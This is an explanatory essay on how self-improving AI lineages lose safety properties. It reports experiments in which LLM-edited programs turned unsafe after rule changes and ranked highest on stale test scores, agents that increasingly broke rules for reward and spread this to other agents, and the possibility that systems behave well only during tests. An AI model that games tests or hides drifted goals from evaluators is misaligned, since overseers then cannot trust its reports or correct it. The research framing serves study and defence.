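In 22 of the 24 lineages edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, the current program became unsafe as soon as the rules changed. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to miss work they were allowed to do, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct. These failures were not independent, since one change in the environment exposed similar shortcuts in nearly all of one editor's lineages. An estimate based on the first four generations would have put the risk near zero.

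The faults were easy to repair, but some lineages kept using unsafe programs. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system to choose programs by their recorded test scores. After 100 rounds, 22 of 48 lineages were still using an unsafe program, although each of their archives contained a correct one. The unsafe programs still ranked highest because their scores dated from before the rules changed. When the researchers updated the scores in a matched run, all 48 lineages ended with programs that passed the original tests, although new combinations of events still exposed unsafe behaviour in three of them.

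Retesting only the program that the language model was about to edit did not reduce the number of unsafe programs in use, but retesting the program in use solved the problem on the original tests, even when the model was editing an unsafe one.

Failures also persisted when every proposed replacement failed its tests, because the usual rule was to keep the current program even if it had failed too. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by returning to the founder, which was also a better starting point for repairs. In the same 42 cases, six generations of edits left 14 programs unsafe when they started from the failed code and one when they started from the founder's. The benefit depended on which language model made the edits, and stronger models repaired most of the failures even without returning to the founder.

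The programs could improve safely. With full testing in every generation, the final programs were all correct and used over 43 per cent less computation on average, not counting the tests.

The experiment shows how a lineage can restore a lost property. An animal species can't bring back an ancestor, but a developer can keep the founder, test it under current conditions and return to it if necessary. But the programs in the experiment had no goals of their own, and people wrote the rules they had to follow. A system whose goals had changed might behave well during tests, which would make the loss much harder to detect.

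### Agents that change with experience

An agent's behaviour can also drift during use, before anyone designs a successor. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) put two fairly small language models in situations where breaking a rule could bring a larger reward than following it. As the models learned from experience, they increasingly broke the rules they had followed at first. In groups of agents, successful rule-breaking spread from one agent to another.

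The researchers set up the rewards to make rule-breaking attractive, so the results can't show how often ordinary use would have the same effect. They do suggest that drift can have a consistent direction, which carries a lineage much further than random errors would.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues studied four things an agent can change about itself: its model, memory, tools and workflow. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and others created or reused tools with security flaws. A designer that copied its weights perfectly might therefore still fail to pass on its behaviour, because part of that behaviour depends on its memory and tools. The experiments measured behaviour, which can change without a change in goals. For instance, an agent might reuse a faulty tool because it didn't notice the fault.

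### AI systems as alignment researchers

If AI systems became good at alignment research, the risk of losing a goal might fall with each generation. OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested part of the problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained GPT-4 on answers, including mistakes, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, their best method produced a model about as good as GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below what GPT-4 could do. A weaker system can therefore train a stronger one to outperform it, at least on tasks like these.

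The researchers could measure this because they had the correct answers. No such answers exist for judging whether a successor shares its designer's goals, and a flawed measure of alignment would reward successors that only appear aligned.

Developers would also have to trust the system doing the research. If its goals were slightly wrong, it could align its successor with them perfectly and still pass on the mistake. Lo and Zhao warn that errors in the target used to judge improvements may persist across generations. Developers would therefore need a way to correct a lineage's goals as well as preserve them.
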